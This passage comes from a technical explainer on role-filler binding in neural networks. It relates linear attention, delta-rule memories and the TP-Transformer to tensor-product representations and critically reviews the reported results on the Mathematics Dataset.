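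TPR-RNN was also limited by reading sentence by sentence. It does worse when it reads bAbI word by word, and on simple algorithmic problems, according to *Learning Associative Inference Using Fast Weight Memory* by Schlag, Munkhdalai and Schmidhuber (2020). They replaced its three operations with a single one, similar to the write operation but with a learned strength between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the old value to overwrite. On a continuous stream of bAbI stories, read word by word, the new network answered 96.8% of questions correctly, against 87.7% for a version of the transformer. In *Attention-based Iterative Decomposition for Tensor Product Representation*, Park, Choi and Lee (2024) found that the small networks that extract entities and relations often split unfamiliar inputs badly, and designed an attention module to replace them.

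With either change, the network still has to process text in order. Each update begins by retrieving what earlier updates stored in the memory, so the network can't work on the tenth sentence until it has finished the ninth. A transformer can process all the positions in a training text at once, which makes it much faster to train on large amounts of text.

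## Is ordinary attention already a form of role-filler binding?

TPR-RNN stores its bindings in one running sum, while a transformer keeps a separate key and value for every position. But if we remove the softmax from attention, the two kinds of memory are the same.

### Attention without the softmax

Without the softmax and the division by √d, attention weights each value by the inner product of its key with the query:

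y = Σ vⱼ(kⱼ · q) = (Σ vⱼkⱼᵀ)q = Wq

The first expression computes all the scores and then adds up the weighted values. The last one adds up the outer products first and then multiplies the resulting matrix W by the query. W is a tensor-product representation with the keys as roles and the values as fillers, and multiplying by the query does the unbinding. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber note this correspondence with Smolensky's theory in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021). The correspondence is an algebraic identity, so it holds whatever the network has learned.

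"Role" here means only the address used to look up a value. If the key encodes the word "Mary" and the value encodes where she is, then "Mary" is the role, although in a grammatical analysis it would be a filler.

According to *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022), Jimmy Ba and colleagues showed in 2016 that attention without normalisation is equivalent to a fast weight programmer, a design Schmidhuber published in the early 1990s. In a fast weight programmer, one network changes the weights of another, called fast weights, while processing an input. In attention, W corresponds to the fast weights, and the learned matrices that produce the keys, values and queries are the slow weights.

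Angelos Katharopoulos and colleagues turned the idea into a practical transformer in 2020. Their linear attention applies a fixed function φ to keys and queries to make every weight positive, and divides the result by the total weight. The roles are the vectors φ(k). With 64 entries per key and value, W has 4,096 numbers however long the text is. Ordinary attention stores 128 numbers per position, so it takes more memory than W once the text is longer than 32 positions.

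W can hold only a limited number of bindings. Schlag and colleagues trained networks to store random pairs and then retrieve the value for one key. With 64-dimensional keys, linear attention began to make errors at about 60 pairs, close to the limit for exact unbinding, because 64 dimensions allow at most 64 linearly independent keys.

A function φ that lengthens the keys raises the limit. In the simplest version that Schlag and colleagues describe, a two-entry key becomes a four-entry key with one nonzero entry, whose position depends on the signs of the original two, so keys in different quadrants become orthogonal. In the retrieval test, when 64-entry keys were lengthened to 128, 256 or 384 entries, errors began when the number of stored associations was close to the new key length. Lengthening the keys helped less with predicting text, perhaps because that rarely requires exact retrieval.

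### Overwriting a binding

A network that only adds outer products also cannot correct an old binding. Suppose the keys are John = (1, 0) and Mary = (0, 1), and the values are office = (2, 1), kitchen = (1, 3) and garden = (4, 0). John is in the office and Mary is in the kitchen, so W has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 3). If Mary moves to the garden and the network adds the new binding, the query "Mary" returns kitchen + garden, or (5, 3).

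Schlag and colleagues replace the addition with the delta rule, which the earlier successor to TPR-RNN also used:

W ← W + β(v − Wk)kᵀ

Here Wk is the old value, v is the new one and β is the learned strength of the overwriting. Another rule from the same period, by Hao Peng and colleagues, instead multiplies the whole memory by 1 − β before adding β times the new binding. With β = 1, the three rules give:

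| Rule | Query "John" | Query "Mary" |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | (2, 1), office | (5, 3), kitchen + garden |
| Fading the whole memory | (0, 0), nothing | (4, 0), garden |
| Delta rule | (2, 1), office | (4, 0), garden |

With β = ½, the fading rule and the delta rule both set Mary's location vector halfway between those for the kitchen and the garden, but the fading rule also halves John's location vector. The delta rule leaves John's vector unchanged only because the keys are orthogonal. If the keys had length 1 and an inner product of 0.6, the output for John would shift by 0.6 times the correction to Mary's.

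The benefit carried over to real text. Schlag and colleagues trained models with about 90 million parameters on Wikipedia articles and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between. They let the memory run on from one stretch of text to the next, and compared the results with Transformer-XL, a transformer that keeps a window of earlier text:

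| Model | Numbers in memory | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Linear attention, addition | 0.13 million | over 260 |
| Linear attention, delta rule | 0.13 million | 29.4 |
| Transformer-XL | 0.13 million | 65.5 |
| Transformer-XL | 1.05 million | 30.1 |
| Transformer-XL | 6.29 million | 25.5 |

The delta rule therefore made much better use of a small memory, but ordinary attention was still ahead when it had enough space.

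### Delta-rule models in 2026

Some large language models now use delta-rule memories. *Complex KDA* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) lists recent models from the Qwen team that use Gated DeltaNet, and others from the Kimi team, Z.ai, Upstage and inclusionAI that use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA). Both designs let old bindings fade before each delta-rule update. Gated DeltaNet multiplies the whole memory by one factor, while KDA uses a separate factor for each key dimension. *Gated DeltaNet-2* (NVIDIA, 2026) also controls the strength of erasing separately from the strength of writing.

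These models avoid the slow training of TPR-RNN. Each update is linear in W, so a program can combine the updates for a whole chunk of text using matrix multiplications instead of performing them one by one.

Some variants allow β to go up to 2, which lets a single update exchange the fillers of two roles. In the example above, an update with β = 2, the key (1, −1)/√2 and a value of zero swaps the columns of W, so John and Mary switch roles. Siems and colleagues combine this range with fading factors that can be negative. They prove that one layer of the resulting model can track any series of rearrangements of four items, even if each rearrangement arrives as a single input. One layer of Gated DeltaNet can't do this at fixed numerical precision. In a comparison of language models with 1.3 billion parameters, their model performed about as well as KDA and better than a transformer.

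Retrieval remains a weakness, at least in small models. *SWGDN* (Song, 2026) tested models with 340 million parameters on finding a fact hidden in long texts, some of them four times as long as any the models had trained on. Gated DeltaNet-2 averaged 35.0%. The score rose to 44.9% when the model formed each key and value by attending to the last four positions instead of using a fixed local average.

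### What the softmax changes

Most transformers still use the softmax, which weights each value by exp(k · q) and divides by the sum of these weights over all keys. The output is no longer linear in the query, so no fixed matrix W gives the right output for every query. The network has to store each key and value separately.

In return, the softmax suppresses crosstalk. Suppose the right key has an inner product of 5 with the query and ten wrong keys have inner products of 1 each. Without the softmax, the wrong values together get twice the weight of the right one. With the softmax, the right value gets 85% of the weight, and doubling every inner product raises that to 99.7%. In Schlag and colleagues' retrieval test, softmax attention did better than every linear version, although it had trouble learning to store more than 500 pairs.

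It is still possible to write softmax attention as a tensor-product representation, but only with infinitely long roles. The square of k · q is the inner product of k ⊗ k and q ⊗ q, and the same goes for higher powers. Since the exponential is a sum of all the powers, exp(k · q) is the inner product of φ(k) and φ(q), where

φ(k) = (1, k, k ⊗ k/√2, k ⊗ k ⊗ k/√6, …)

Any number of different keys then have linearly independent roles, so the dimension of the keys no longer sets a hard limit. This is also mathematically true, but it explains little about how the network works, because no transformer builds the infinite sum.

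Softmax attention also differs from exact unbinding in two ways. Its weights are always positive, so every output contains some of every value. Since the weights also sum to one, attention returns a weighted average of the stored values even when no key fits the query, whereas unbinding an empty role from a tensor-product representation returns zero.

More importantly, the output doesn't contain the key. The key determines how much of a value the network retrieves, but the network adds only the value to the vector at the current position. Softmax attention therefore resembles unbinding more than binding, and the TP-Transformer introduces a role vector at this step.

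### Attention as soft binding

In *Attention as Binding*, Dhayalkar (2026) interprets the whole transformer as an approximate vector symbolic architecture. Queries and keys define roles, values supply fillers, the softmax performs soft unbinding, and the residual connections superpose the results. Dhayalkar expects this account to fit best when keys are nearly orthogonal and each query puts most of its weight on a few positions. When keys overlap or attention is spread out, bindings should interfere, and the model might confuse two variables or swap the roles in a premise.

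This is an interpretation. Dhayalkar proposes ways to measure how closely a model fits it, such as inserting known role-filler pairs and testing how well a probe recovers them, but reports no experiments. A model that confuses variables doesn't confirm the account, because such errors can have other causes. If attention outputs contain only values, the residual connections superpose only fillers, and something else has to record their roles.

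*GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (Knittel, Gangavarapu et al., 2024) treats multiplication by a matrix M as binding, so that M × cats + dogs differs from M × dogs + cats. With one matrix per role, this is a compressed tensor-product representation, because the result is a linear function of f ⊗ r, the tensor product of the filler and role vectors. Each attention head multiplies what it retrieves by its own matrices, so it can mark a value as coming from that head. But it uses the same matrices whichever key matched, so the mark doesn't identify the key.

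Knittel and colleagues looked for signs of role-filler binding in the smallest version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. They found that its word vectors, and the rows or columns of its attention matrices, are nearly orthogonal, as a vector symbolic architecture requires. But random vectors with the same number of dimensions are nearly orthogonal too, so this doesn't show that training produced a binding scheme.

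Knittel and colleagues also tried to match the input weights of individual neurons with plain sums of word vectors. In the first layer, the sums (some of which included attention outputs) reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 for more than 80% of neurons. However, they searched about 50,000 word vectors with 768 entries each. Even if those vectors were random, the sum of the best 40 would have a similarity of roughly 0.6 with any direction. The paper reports no comparison with random weights.

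The words Knittel and colleagues found are more convincing than the percentages. One neuron matched "remarked", "commented", "complained" and "said", and another matched a long list of first names. Chance wouldn't produce such lists. The lists suggest that GPT-2 represents sets of words by adding vectors, which is superposition, but they don't show that it binds words to roles. Knittel and colleagues call their findings preliminary.

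### A transformer that executes symbolic rules

*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) takes a different approach. It builds a transformer by hand to see whether the network can do in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. In one task, the input shows that "B C V D E" becomes "D E V B C", and then gives "F G V J K L", which should become "J K L V F G". The symbols have no meaning, so the network can only rely on the pattern.

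The vector at each position has one register for each variable, such as the symbol, its position or the part of the pattern it belongs to. Each register contains a single 1 that marks the variable's value. The vector is therefore a tensor-product representation with variables as roles and values as fillers, both in a local code. Smolensky and colleagues show that the same analysis applies to distributed codes if the vectors are orthogonal and have length 1.

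Each layer carries out one rule of the form "if this condition holds, change these variables". The query lists the values that a key must have, and attention selects the first position where the key matches all of them. The network then adds twice the value vector to the vector at the current position and keeps only the largest entry in each register. If a register holds (1, 0, 0) and the new value is (0, 0, 1), the sum is (1, 0, 2), which becomes (0, 0, 1), so the new filler replaces the old one. Registers that the rule doesn't mention stay the same.

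In the task above, the first rules label the parts of the input. "V" occurs in both the example and the new input, so it is a separator, and the strings before and after it are the first and second fields. In the example's answer, the second field comes before the separator and the first field comes after it. Later rules write the continuation one symbol at a time. After "J", they copy the symbol that followed it in the input, "K". "L" completes the field, so they look up what comes next in the example's answer, which is the separator, and write "V".

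The network got the first 1,000 examples right in each of four tests, including tests with unfamiliar symbols, longer fields and more fields than in the training set. Transformers and other networks that learned the task from examples struggled with these harder tests. The perfect score confirms that the hand-written program is correct. Smolensky and colleagues also prove that their rule language can express any computation a Turing machine can perform, given enough positions to serve as the machine's tape.

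Unlike a standard transformer, the network has one attention head per layer and no feed-forward networks, its attention picks a single position instead of using a softmax, and it can repeat a block of layers until a condition is met. Each new position also starts with the full final vector of the previous one, while an ordinary language model receives only the chosen word. The program for these tasks can't yet handle patterns nested inside other patterns.

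Smolensky and colleagues stress that their work concerns what a transformer can compute, not what it can learn. The program has 29 rules and uses one layer for each. Trained transformers managed the basic task with far fewer layers, so they can't be running the program one rule per layer, but they may still use similar registers in a distributed code. The construction makes that hypothesis precise enough to test, but only measurements on trained models, like those of McCoy and colleagues, can show whether it is true.

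## How does the TP-Transformer bind a role to what attention retrieves?

An ordinary attention head adds the value it retrieves to the vector at the current position, with no indication of the role that value plays there. The TP-Transformer, introduced by Schlag, Smolensky and colleagues (2019) in *Enhancing the Transformer With Explicit Relational Encoding for Math Problem Solving*, binds each retrieved value to a role by multiplying it by a role vector before adding it. They built the network for the Mathematics Dataset, the collection of generated questions that separates interpolation from extrapolation, and it scored slightly higher there than an ordinary transformer.

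The TP-Transformer paper describes attention as a graph. When a head at one position puts most of its weight on another position, information flows between them along an arrow labeled with the head's number. With eight heads, there are only eight labels. The TP-Transformer replaces each label with a vector, so two relations can be similar to each other, and one head can use different relations at different positions.

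### The equations for one head

The network has the same layout as the original transformer. A six-layer encoder reads the question character by character, and a six-layer decoder writes the answer. Each position t has a vector zₜ with 512 entries, and each attention layer has eight heads.

A head computes a query, a key and a value from zₜ as usual. It also multiplies zₜ by a fourth learned matrix, R, and adds a learned constant vector, b. The result is the role:

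rₜ = Rzₜ + b

All four vectors have 64 entries. Attention gives each position i a weight αₜᵢ in the ordinary way, and the weighted sum of the values is the filler:

fₜ = Σᵢ αₜᵢvᵢ

The head then binds the filler to the role with the Hadamard product, fₜ ⊙ rₜ. Finally, each head multiplies its binding by its own output matrix, O, to get 512 entries again, and the layer adds up the results from all the heads (along with some constants):

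output = Σ O(fₜ ⊙ rₜ)

A residual connection adds this output to zₜ, and a feed-forward network follows. Schlag and colleagues interpret the output as the tensor-product representation of a structure with eight constituents, one per head.

The role depends on the position that retrieves the value, not the one that supplies it. If a head divides its attention between two positions, both values get the same role, so the binding doesn't record which value came from which position. Schlag and colleagues think of the query as a search for the role's filler, but separate matrices produce the query and the role, so training has to coordinate them.

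Ordinary attention is a special case of this design. If R is zero and every entry of b is 1, the role is a vector of ones and multiplying by it changes nothing. The TP-Transformer can therefore do anything an ordinary transformer of the same dimensions can do, but it doesn't have to use its roles. The extra matrices raise the number of weights from 44.2 million to 49.1 million. In the first version of the paper, Schlag and colleagues also describe multiplying each character's input vector by a role computed from that vector.

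A filler can carry a lot of information. Schlag and colleagues tried to reconstruct a position's full vector from a single head's value vector, which has an eighth as many entries. A linear map left a mean squared error of only about 0.017, where the entries of the full vector have a mean square of about 1. They used just 100 samples, so this figure may slightly understate the error, but it suggests that a head retrieves nearly everything at the attended position, including any bindings from earlier layers. If so, a filler can be a whole sub-expression, as in Smolensky's trees.

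### Why the output is quadratic

If we hold the attention weights fixed and ignore the constants, the filler and the role are both linear in the layer's input vectors, so their product multiplies entries of one input vector by entries of another. Doubling every input would double the output of an ordinary attention layer but quadruple the output of this one. Each further layer can double the number of entries multiplied together, so six layers can produce products of 64 input entries, even without the feed-forward networks.

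Binding lets the effect of a retrieved word depend on the word that retrieves it. Suppose "tea" and "dog" each retrieve the adjective in front of them. In an ordinary attention layer, replacing "cold" with "hot" changes the vectors at "tea" and "dog" by the same amount. In a TP-Transformer, the change is the difference between the two adjectives' values, multiplied by the role, which can differ between "tea" and "dog". The layer can therefore treat "hot dog" as an exception, which Smolensky showed a single linear layer can't do. An ordinary transformer has to handle the exception in a later step, such as the feed-forward network.

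### An ambiguity in stacked attention

Schlag and colleagues argue that stacking layers of ordinary attention leads to the binding problem. They compare the formulas (a/b)/(c/d) and (a/d)/(c/b), which contain the same symbols but pair them differently.

The argument uses a simplified transformer with one head per layer and residual connections, but no feed-forward networks, normalisation or constants. In the first layer, each numerator attends only to its denominator, so in the first formula a retrieves b and c retrieves d. In the second layer, another position attends equally to a and c, so it receives half the sum of their vectors.

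For example, let a = (1, 0), c = (0, 1), b = (2, 0) and d = (0, 2), and let all the value and output matrices leave vectors unchanged. For the TP-Transformer, let the role at a be (1, 2) and the role at c be (2, 1).

| Network | Formula | Vector at a | Vector at c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | (a/b)/(c/d) | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (3, 3) |
| Ordinary | (a/d)/(c/b) | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | (3, 3) |
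| TP-Transformer | (a/b)/(c/d) | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (3, 3) |
| TP-Transformer | (a/d)/(c/b) | (1, 4) | (4, 1) | (5, 5) |

In the last row, for instance, a retrieves d = (0, 2), multiplies it by its own role to get (0, 4), and adds this to (1, 0). The TP-Transformer's sums for the two formulas differ, whereas the ordinary network's second layer gets the same sum for both because it adds a, b, c and d in either case. This is the same problem that a sum of word vectors had with "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats", but one layer later.

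### Does the ambiguity affect real transformers?

The ordinary network's first layer produces different vectors for the two formulas. At a and c, they are (3, 0) and (0, 3) for one formula and (1, 2) and (2, 1) for the other, but both pairs add up to (3, 3). A real transformer has a feed-forward network between the two attention layers, and a single unit in it is enough to distinguish the formulas. Suppose the unit subtracts 2 from the first entry of a vector and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. It outputs 1 for (3, 0) and 0 for the other three vectors. If the network stores this output in the vector at each position, the sum for the first formula contains a 1 that the sum for the second formula lacks.

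The second attention layer could also separate the formulas by itself. If it put twice as much weight on a as on c, it would get (2, 1) for the first formula and about (1.3, 1.7) for the second. Or it could use one head for a and another for c, with different output matrices.

Schlag and colleagues concede that an ordinary transformer can use other heads or the nonlinear maps between layers to keep the pairs apart, though they doubt that it would separate them cleanly. They think their argument is stronger for a transformer variant without feed-forward layers. The argument shows that an ordinary transformer needs some other component to separate the pairs, but it doesn't show that trained transformers fail to do so.

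Having roles doesn't guarantee a separation either. If a and c both have the role (1, 2), the sum is (3, 5) for both formulas. In general, the two sums differ by

(b − d) ⊙ (rₐ − r꜀)

where rₐ and r꜀ are the roles at a and c. This is zero if the roles are equal, so a role that meant only "has a denominator" would be useless here. The roles have to distinguish one numerator from the other. They can do so, because each position computes its role from its own vector, which contains information about its symbol and where it is.

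The difference can also be zero when the roles are unequal. If b and d differ only in their first entry and the roles differ only in their second entry, every product in the formula is zero. With the full tensor product, the difference would be (b − d) ⊗ (rₐ − r꜀), which is zero only if the fillers or the roles are identical.

### Why not use the full tensor product?

The tensor product of a 64-entry filler and a 64-entry role has 4,096 entries. To turn it back into 512 entries, each head would need an output matrix with about 2.1 million weights instead of 33,000. The network has 18 attention layers because each decoder layer has two, one for the question and one for the answer so far. The output matrices alone would have about 300 million weights, six times as many as the whole TP-Transformer.

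Schlag and colleagues could have afforded the full product only by shrinking the vectors, and the smaller vectors proved too small for the task. They therefore kept only the diagonal of the table, which is the Hadamard product, but expected the full product to work better once computers could handle it. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz (2026), in *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization*, do use the full product, with a separate output role for each head, though only in a single layer that receives hand-made descriptions of objects. (The similarly named method that Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduce in *Tensor Product Attention Is All You Need* is a different thing, which factorises queries, keys and values to save memory.)

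Schlag and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for the Hadamard product. A head has room for 64 numbers, so the question is which 64 numbers best summarise the 64 × 64 table frᵀ. The derivation goes as follows:

1. Across all positions and inputs, the tables vary more in some directions than in others. The best summary keeps the 64 directions with the most variation.
2. Suppose each of these directions is itself an outer product, mnᵀ, of a filler direction m and a role direction n. Suppose also that the 64 filler directions are orthogonal to each other, and that the 64 role directions are too.
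3. The amount of the table frᵀ that lies along mnᵀ is mᵀ(frᵀ)n = (m · f)(n · r), which is one number computed from the filler times one number computed from the role.
4. The 64 numbers together are therefore the Hadamard product of two vectors, one containing every m · f and the other every n · r.
5. Both vectors are linear functions of the original filler and role. The network already computes fillers and roles with learned matrices, so it can learn matrices that produce the new vectors directly.

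The second step is the weak point. For any single table, singular value decomposition finds directions that pair up in this way. But the network needs one set of 64 directions for all the tables a head produces, and the best set generally doesn't have this form. Its directions may not be outer products, and even if they are, several may share a role direction. For example, if the fillers vary a lot but the role is nearly constant, the best directions combine many different m's with the same n.

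The best 64 numbers may also be a poor summary. If the entries of fillers and roles were independent random numbers with mean zero and equal variance, all 4,096 directions would account for equal shares of the variation, so any 64 of them would preserve only 1/64 of it. In the first version of the paper, Schlag and colleagues presented the derivation only as a setting in which the Hadamard product can be optimal. They omitted this qualification from the final version, and *Enriching Transformers with Structured Tensor-Product Representations for Abstractive Summarization* (Jiang, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2021) cites the result as established.

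A better justification comes from earlier work on answering questions about images. A bilinear function of two vectors is a weighted sum of products of an entry from one vector and an entry from the other. *Hadamard Product for Low-rank Bilinear Pooling* (Kim, On and colleagues, 2016) computes such functions by applying a learned matrix to each vector, taking the Hadamard product of the results and applying a third learned matrix. If the Hadamard product has enough entries, this method can compute any bilinear function, and with fewer it can compute those of limited rank. A TP-Transformer head applies the same method to a position's own vector and the average of the vectors it attends to, using a Hadamard product with 64 entries. This is true whatever the principal directions are, and the learned matrices don't have to be orthogonal, so several products can share a role direction. But it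 doesn't make the Hadamard product the best possible compression.

Kim and colleagues also compared their method with one that applies fixed random projections and then compresses the outer product by convolution, as Plate did. Their network answered 65.1% of the questions correctly with 51.9 million weights, while the other network answered 64.2% with 69.2 million. The networks differed in other ways too, so this is only mild evidence that learned matrices with a Hadamard product compress better than random ones with a convolution.

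### Roles and gates

Neural networks used entry-by-entry multiplication long before the TP-Transformer. In LSTMs and many other designs, a gate multiplies each entry of a vector by a number between 0 and 1, which the network computes from its current input. A gate of (0.9, 0.1) turns (2, 5) into (1.8, 0.5), keeping most of the first entry and little of the second. The entries of a role are not limited to the range from 0 to 1, so a role can also enlarge an entry or reverse its sign.

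Schlag and colleagues compare the TP-Transformer with the Gated Transformer-XL from *Stabilizing Transformers for Reinforcement Learning* (Parisotto, Song and colleagues, 2019). The Gated Transformer-XL replaces the residual connections with gates, so its gates act on the output of a whole attention layer. The TP-Transformer multiplies each head's filler by its own role before adding the heads together, so it can give different roles to what different heads retrieve.

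The TP-Transformer that Jiang and colleagues built for summarising texts instead combines the heads first and computes the roles from the result. Each head's share of the role is a weighted average of 50 learned vectors, with a softmax setting the weights. The network then multiplies the combined filler F by the role R and adds F, giving R ⊙ F + F. By Schlag and colleagues' criterion, this is closer to a gate on the whole layer.

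A later gate matches the 2019 role almost exactly. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested more than 30 ways of adding gates to transformers. In the best one, each head computes a gate from the position's own vector and multiplies it with the retrieved value, just before the output matrix. This is the TP-Transformer's equation with a sigmoid function, which squeezes every entry of the role into the range from 0 to 1. They trained models with 15 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) and measured perplexity, where lower is better:

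| Gate | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 6.026 |
| None, but 16 more query heads per layer | 5.953 |
| Before the output matrix, one per head | 5.761 |
| Before the output matrix, shared by all heads | 5.801 |
| Before the output matrix, one per head, no upper limit | 5.822 |
| After the output matrix | 6.017 |

The extra heads add as many weights as the best gate but help much less. The gate with no upper limit is closest to a TP-Transformer role because it leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, though it shrinks negative ones towards zero.

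Qiu and colleagues give two reasons for the improvement, neither of which involves roles. First, an ordinary head applies its value matrix and then its output matrix, which together are equivalent to a single matrix. A nonlinear step between them lets the head compute more functions. This explains why a gate after the output matrix hardly helps. Second, the best gates are mostly close to zero, with an average of 0.12, so they discard much of what the head retrieves. When Qiu and colleagues restricted the gates to values between 0.5 and 1, perplexity rose to 5.900.

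Discarding is useful because softmax attention returns something even when no key matches the query. The models without gates put an average of 47% of their attention on the first token of the text, apparently because that attention wasn't needed elsewhere. With the best gates, the figure fell to 5%.

A TP-Transformer's roles also put a multiplication between the two matrices and can also be close to zero, so the network could do better than an ordinary transformer without using its role vectors to represent roles. To find out whether it uses them that way, we have to look at the vectors it learned.

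### What the learned roles look like

Schlag and colleagues collected the role vectors that one randomly chosen head in the encoder's last layer produced for 128 arithmetic problems, then grouped them into 20 clusters by similarity. Digits in numerators and digits in denominators fell into separate clusters, although the training data had no such labels. One cluster seemed to represent the ones digit of a number in the numerator, and another the ones digit of a number in the denominator.

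The clusters reflected each number's mathematical function as well as its position in the formula. When a problem divided one fraction by another, the roles in the second fraction were swapped, so its denominator had a numerator's role. This matches the mathematics, since (a/b)/(c/d) equals ad/(bc). Schlag and colleagues suggest that this swap helps the network turn the division into a multiplication.

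In this formula, a and c would therefore have different roles, as the ambiguity argument requires. But in a/b + c/d, a and c are both numerators. If all numerators had exactly the same role, the roles couldn't distinguish this sum from a/d + c/b. The role vectors within a cluster are similar but not identical, so they may still differ enough to distinguish the two sums.

Schlag and colleagues also found that, in three examples, one head in the last layer linked digits to the division sign whose second argument they belonged to. In one example, the head skipped the number −297, which stood between two numbers in a denominator but was itself part of a numerator. They interpret the head as retrieving the operator and binding it to the role "second argument of". However, queries and keys alone determine where a head attends, and an ordinary transformer has those too. The pattern therefore shows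 that the network found the relation, but not that the role vector represents it.

The clusters are better evidence about roles, but they come from one head, and Schlag and colleagues identified the numerator and denominator clusters by eye. They don't report how many digits fell into the wrong cluster, or whether the queries, keys and values would have formed the same clusters.

Russin, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Compositional Processing Emerges in Neural Networks Solving Math Problems*, compared the different kinds of vector in the same trained networks, but to answer a different question. They asked whether the vectors at an operator encode its result, so that a vector at the plus sign in (3 + 4)/7 reflects the sum, 7. They tested whether problems with similar partial results had similar vectors at the operator, and found a correlation of about 0.31 in both the TP-Transformer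 and the ordinary transformer.

Russin and colleagues found qualitatively similar results for queries, keys, values and roles, so the role vectors seem to carry information about quantities as well as structure. In a strict tensor-product representation, changing a number would change only its filler. The TP-Transformer has separate vectors for roles and fillers, but training evidently didn't keep structure and content fully apart.

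## Does the TP-Transformer generalise better than an ordinary transformer?

The TP-Transformer scored slightly higher than an ordinary transformer on mathematics questions and translation, and a modified version did so on most summarisation tests. Unlike SCAN and COGS, these tests did not hold back particular combinations of familiar parts from training, so they are only indirect evidence about compositional generalisation.

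### The Mathematics Dataset

A program generates the questions in the Mathematics Dataset, which fall into 56 types based mostly on a school curriculum up to age 16. Each type has two million training questions. A network reads the question one character at a time, with no indication that "12" is a number or that brackets group terms, and writes its answer the same way. The answer counts as correct only if every character is right.

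Many questions chain several steps. For example, one defines x(g) = 9g + 1, q(c) = 2c + 1 and f(i) = 3i − 39, and asks for f(q(x(a))), which is 54a − 30. The transformer in *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* did poorly on such questions. It scored at least 90% when a question only added and subtracted several numbers, or only multiplied and divided them, but about 50% when a question mixed all four operations with brackets, although the answers were of similar size. A network can add a list of numbers in parallel, but it has to compute what is inside a bracket before it can use the result.

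The same network also made errors that no one who understood the rules would make. It added up six ones correctly but gave 6 as the sum of seven ones. It answered 68 to "Calculate 17 * 4." but 69 when the full stop was missing.

The interpolation test covers all 56 question types, and at most 2% of its questions also occur in the training data. The extrapolation test covers 15 types. Seven have larger numbers or polynomials than in training, six have more terms or longer lists, and two involve drawing more letters from a bag. A network could therefore do badly on extrapolation because it can't multiply large numbers, even if it processes the structure of formulas correctly.

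### The 2019 results

Schlag and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer and three sizes of TP-Transformer:

| Network | Weights | Interpolation | Extrapolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 44.2 million | 79.54% | 53.28% |
| TP-Transformer | 49.1 million | 81.92% | 54.67% |
| TP-Transformer | 43.0 million | 80.52% | 52.04% |
| TP-Transformer | 30.0 million | 79.02% | 54.71% |

The largest TP-Transformer beat the ordinary transformer by 2.4 points on interpolation and 1.4 on extrapolation, but it had 11% more weights. The version with 43.0 million weights is the fairest comparison because it is about the same size as the ordinary transformer. It was only 1.0 point ahead on interpolation, which tests familiar kinds of question, and 1.2 points behind on extrapolation. The design looks better in the smallest version, which had about a third fewer weights than the ordinary transformer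 but was only half a point behind on interpolation and had the best extrapolation score of all.

However, the extrapolation scores of the three TP-Transformers don't increase with size. The middle one scored lowest, 2.7 points below the smallest. That gap is larger than the one between the ordinary transformer and the largest TP-Transformer, so the extrapolation results may be mostly noise. Training the same network from different random starting weights can change its score, but Schlag and colleagues give one figure per network, without error bars or the number of training runs, so there is no way to tell how large this effect was. The choice of test questions can't explain the gap, because with 10,000 questions per type it should shift the averages by only about a tenth of a point.

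The first version of their paper shows how much the length of training matters. It claims an improvement of 8.24 points over the best published result, the 76% that the dataset's creators had reached with their own transformer. This improvement has three parts:

| Change | Interpolation | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Published transformer | 76.00% | |
| Larger transformer, 700,000 training steps | 77.42% | 1.42 |
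| TP-Transformer, 700,000 steps | 80.67% | 3.25 |
| TP-Transformer, 1.7 million steps | 84.24% | 3.57 |

Less than half of the improvement came from switching to the TP-Transformer, and some of that may be due to its extra weights. Another million steps of training contributed slightly more than the switch did. The TP-Transformer was still improving when Schlag and colleagues stopped training it after 25 days, and they didn't report results for an ordinary transformer trained for as long. At 700,000 steps, the TP-Transformer scored 52.5% on extrapolation and the ordinary transformer scored 52.0%.

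### Mixed arithmetic

The largest reported difference is on questions that mix the four operations, where explicit structure ought to help most. Russin and colleagues report about 83% for the TP-Transformer and 61% for the ordinary transformer. They used the networks that Schlag and colleagues had already trained, so this is not a replication. The TP-Transformer had 49 million weights and was trained for 1.7 million steps, while the ordinary transformer had 44 million weights and was trained for 700,000 steps. Across all question types, about half of the gap appeared after the TP-Transformer passed 700,000 steps. Longer training could therefore account for much of the 22-point gap on mixed arithmetic too.

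Russin and colleagues also wrote about 200 simple problems for each of six formulas, using single digits and whole-number answers of at most 20:

| Formula | TP-Transformer | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| (a + b)/c | 100% | 100% |
| (a × b)/(c × d) | 100% | 100% |
| a + b × c | 92% | 38% |
| (a + b × c)/d | 89.5% | 98.5% |
| (a + b)/c + d | 100% | 100% |
| (a + b)/c + (d + e)/f | 96% | 98% |

The TP-Transformer did much better than the ordinary transformer on a + b × c and slightly worse on two longer formulas. The ordinary transformer's failure on a + b × c is odd, because it almost always succeeded when it had to divide the same expression by another number. A general inability to represent structure seems unlikely to produce this pattern.

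Russin and colleagues found that the vectors at each operator correlated with that operator's result at about 0.31 in both networks. The correlation with the results of other operators in the same problem was lower, at 0.12 in the TP-Transformer and 0.17 in the ordinary transformer. In (a + b)/c + d, the TP-Transformer's vectors at the division sign reflected the sum a + b in the first layer and the quotient in later layers, as expected if the network worked outwards from the bracket.

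Both networks seem partly compositional, and the TP-Transformer, despite its built-in binding, no more so than the ordinary transformer. On a + b × c, the vectors at the multiplication sign reflected the product more strongly in the ordinary transformer (0.25 against 0.13), even though it usually got the answer wrong. The vectors at the plus sign, which should reflect the final answer, did so more strongly in the TP-Transformer (0.50 against 0.38). These are only correlations, and a network may encode a partial result without using it. Russin and colleagues suggest that both networks extrapolate badly because they are imperfectly compositional.

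### Choosing roles from a dictionary

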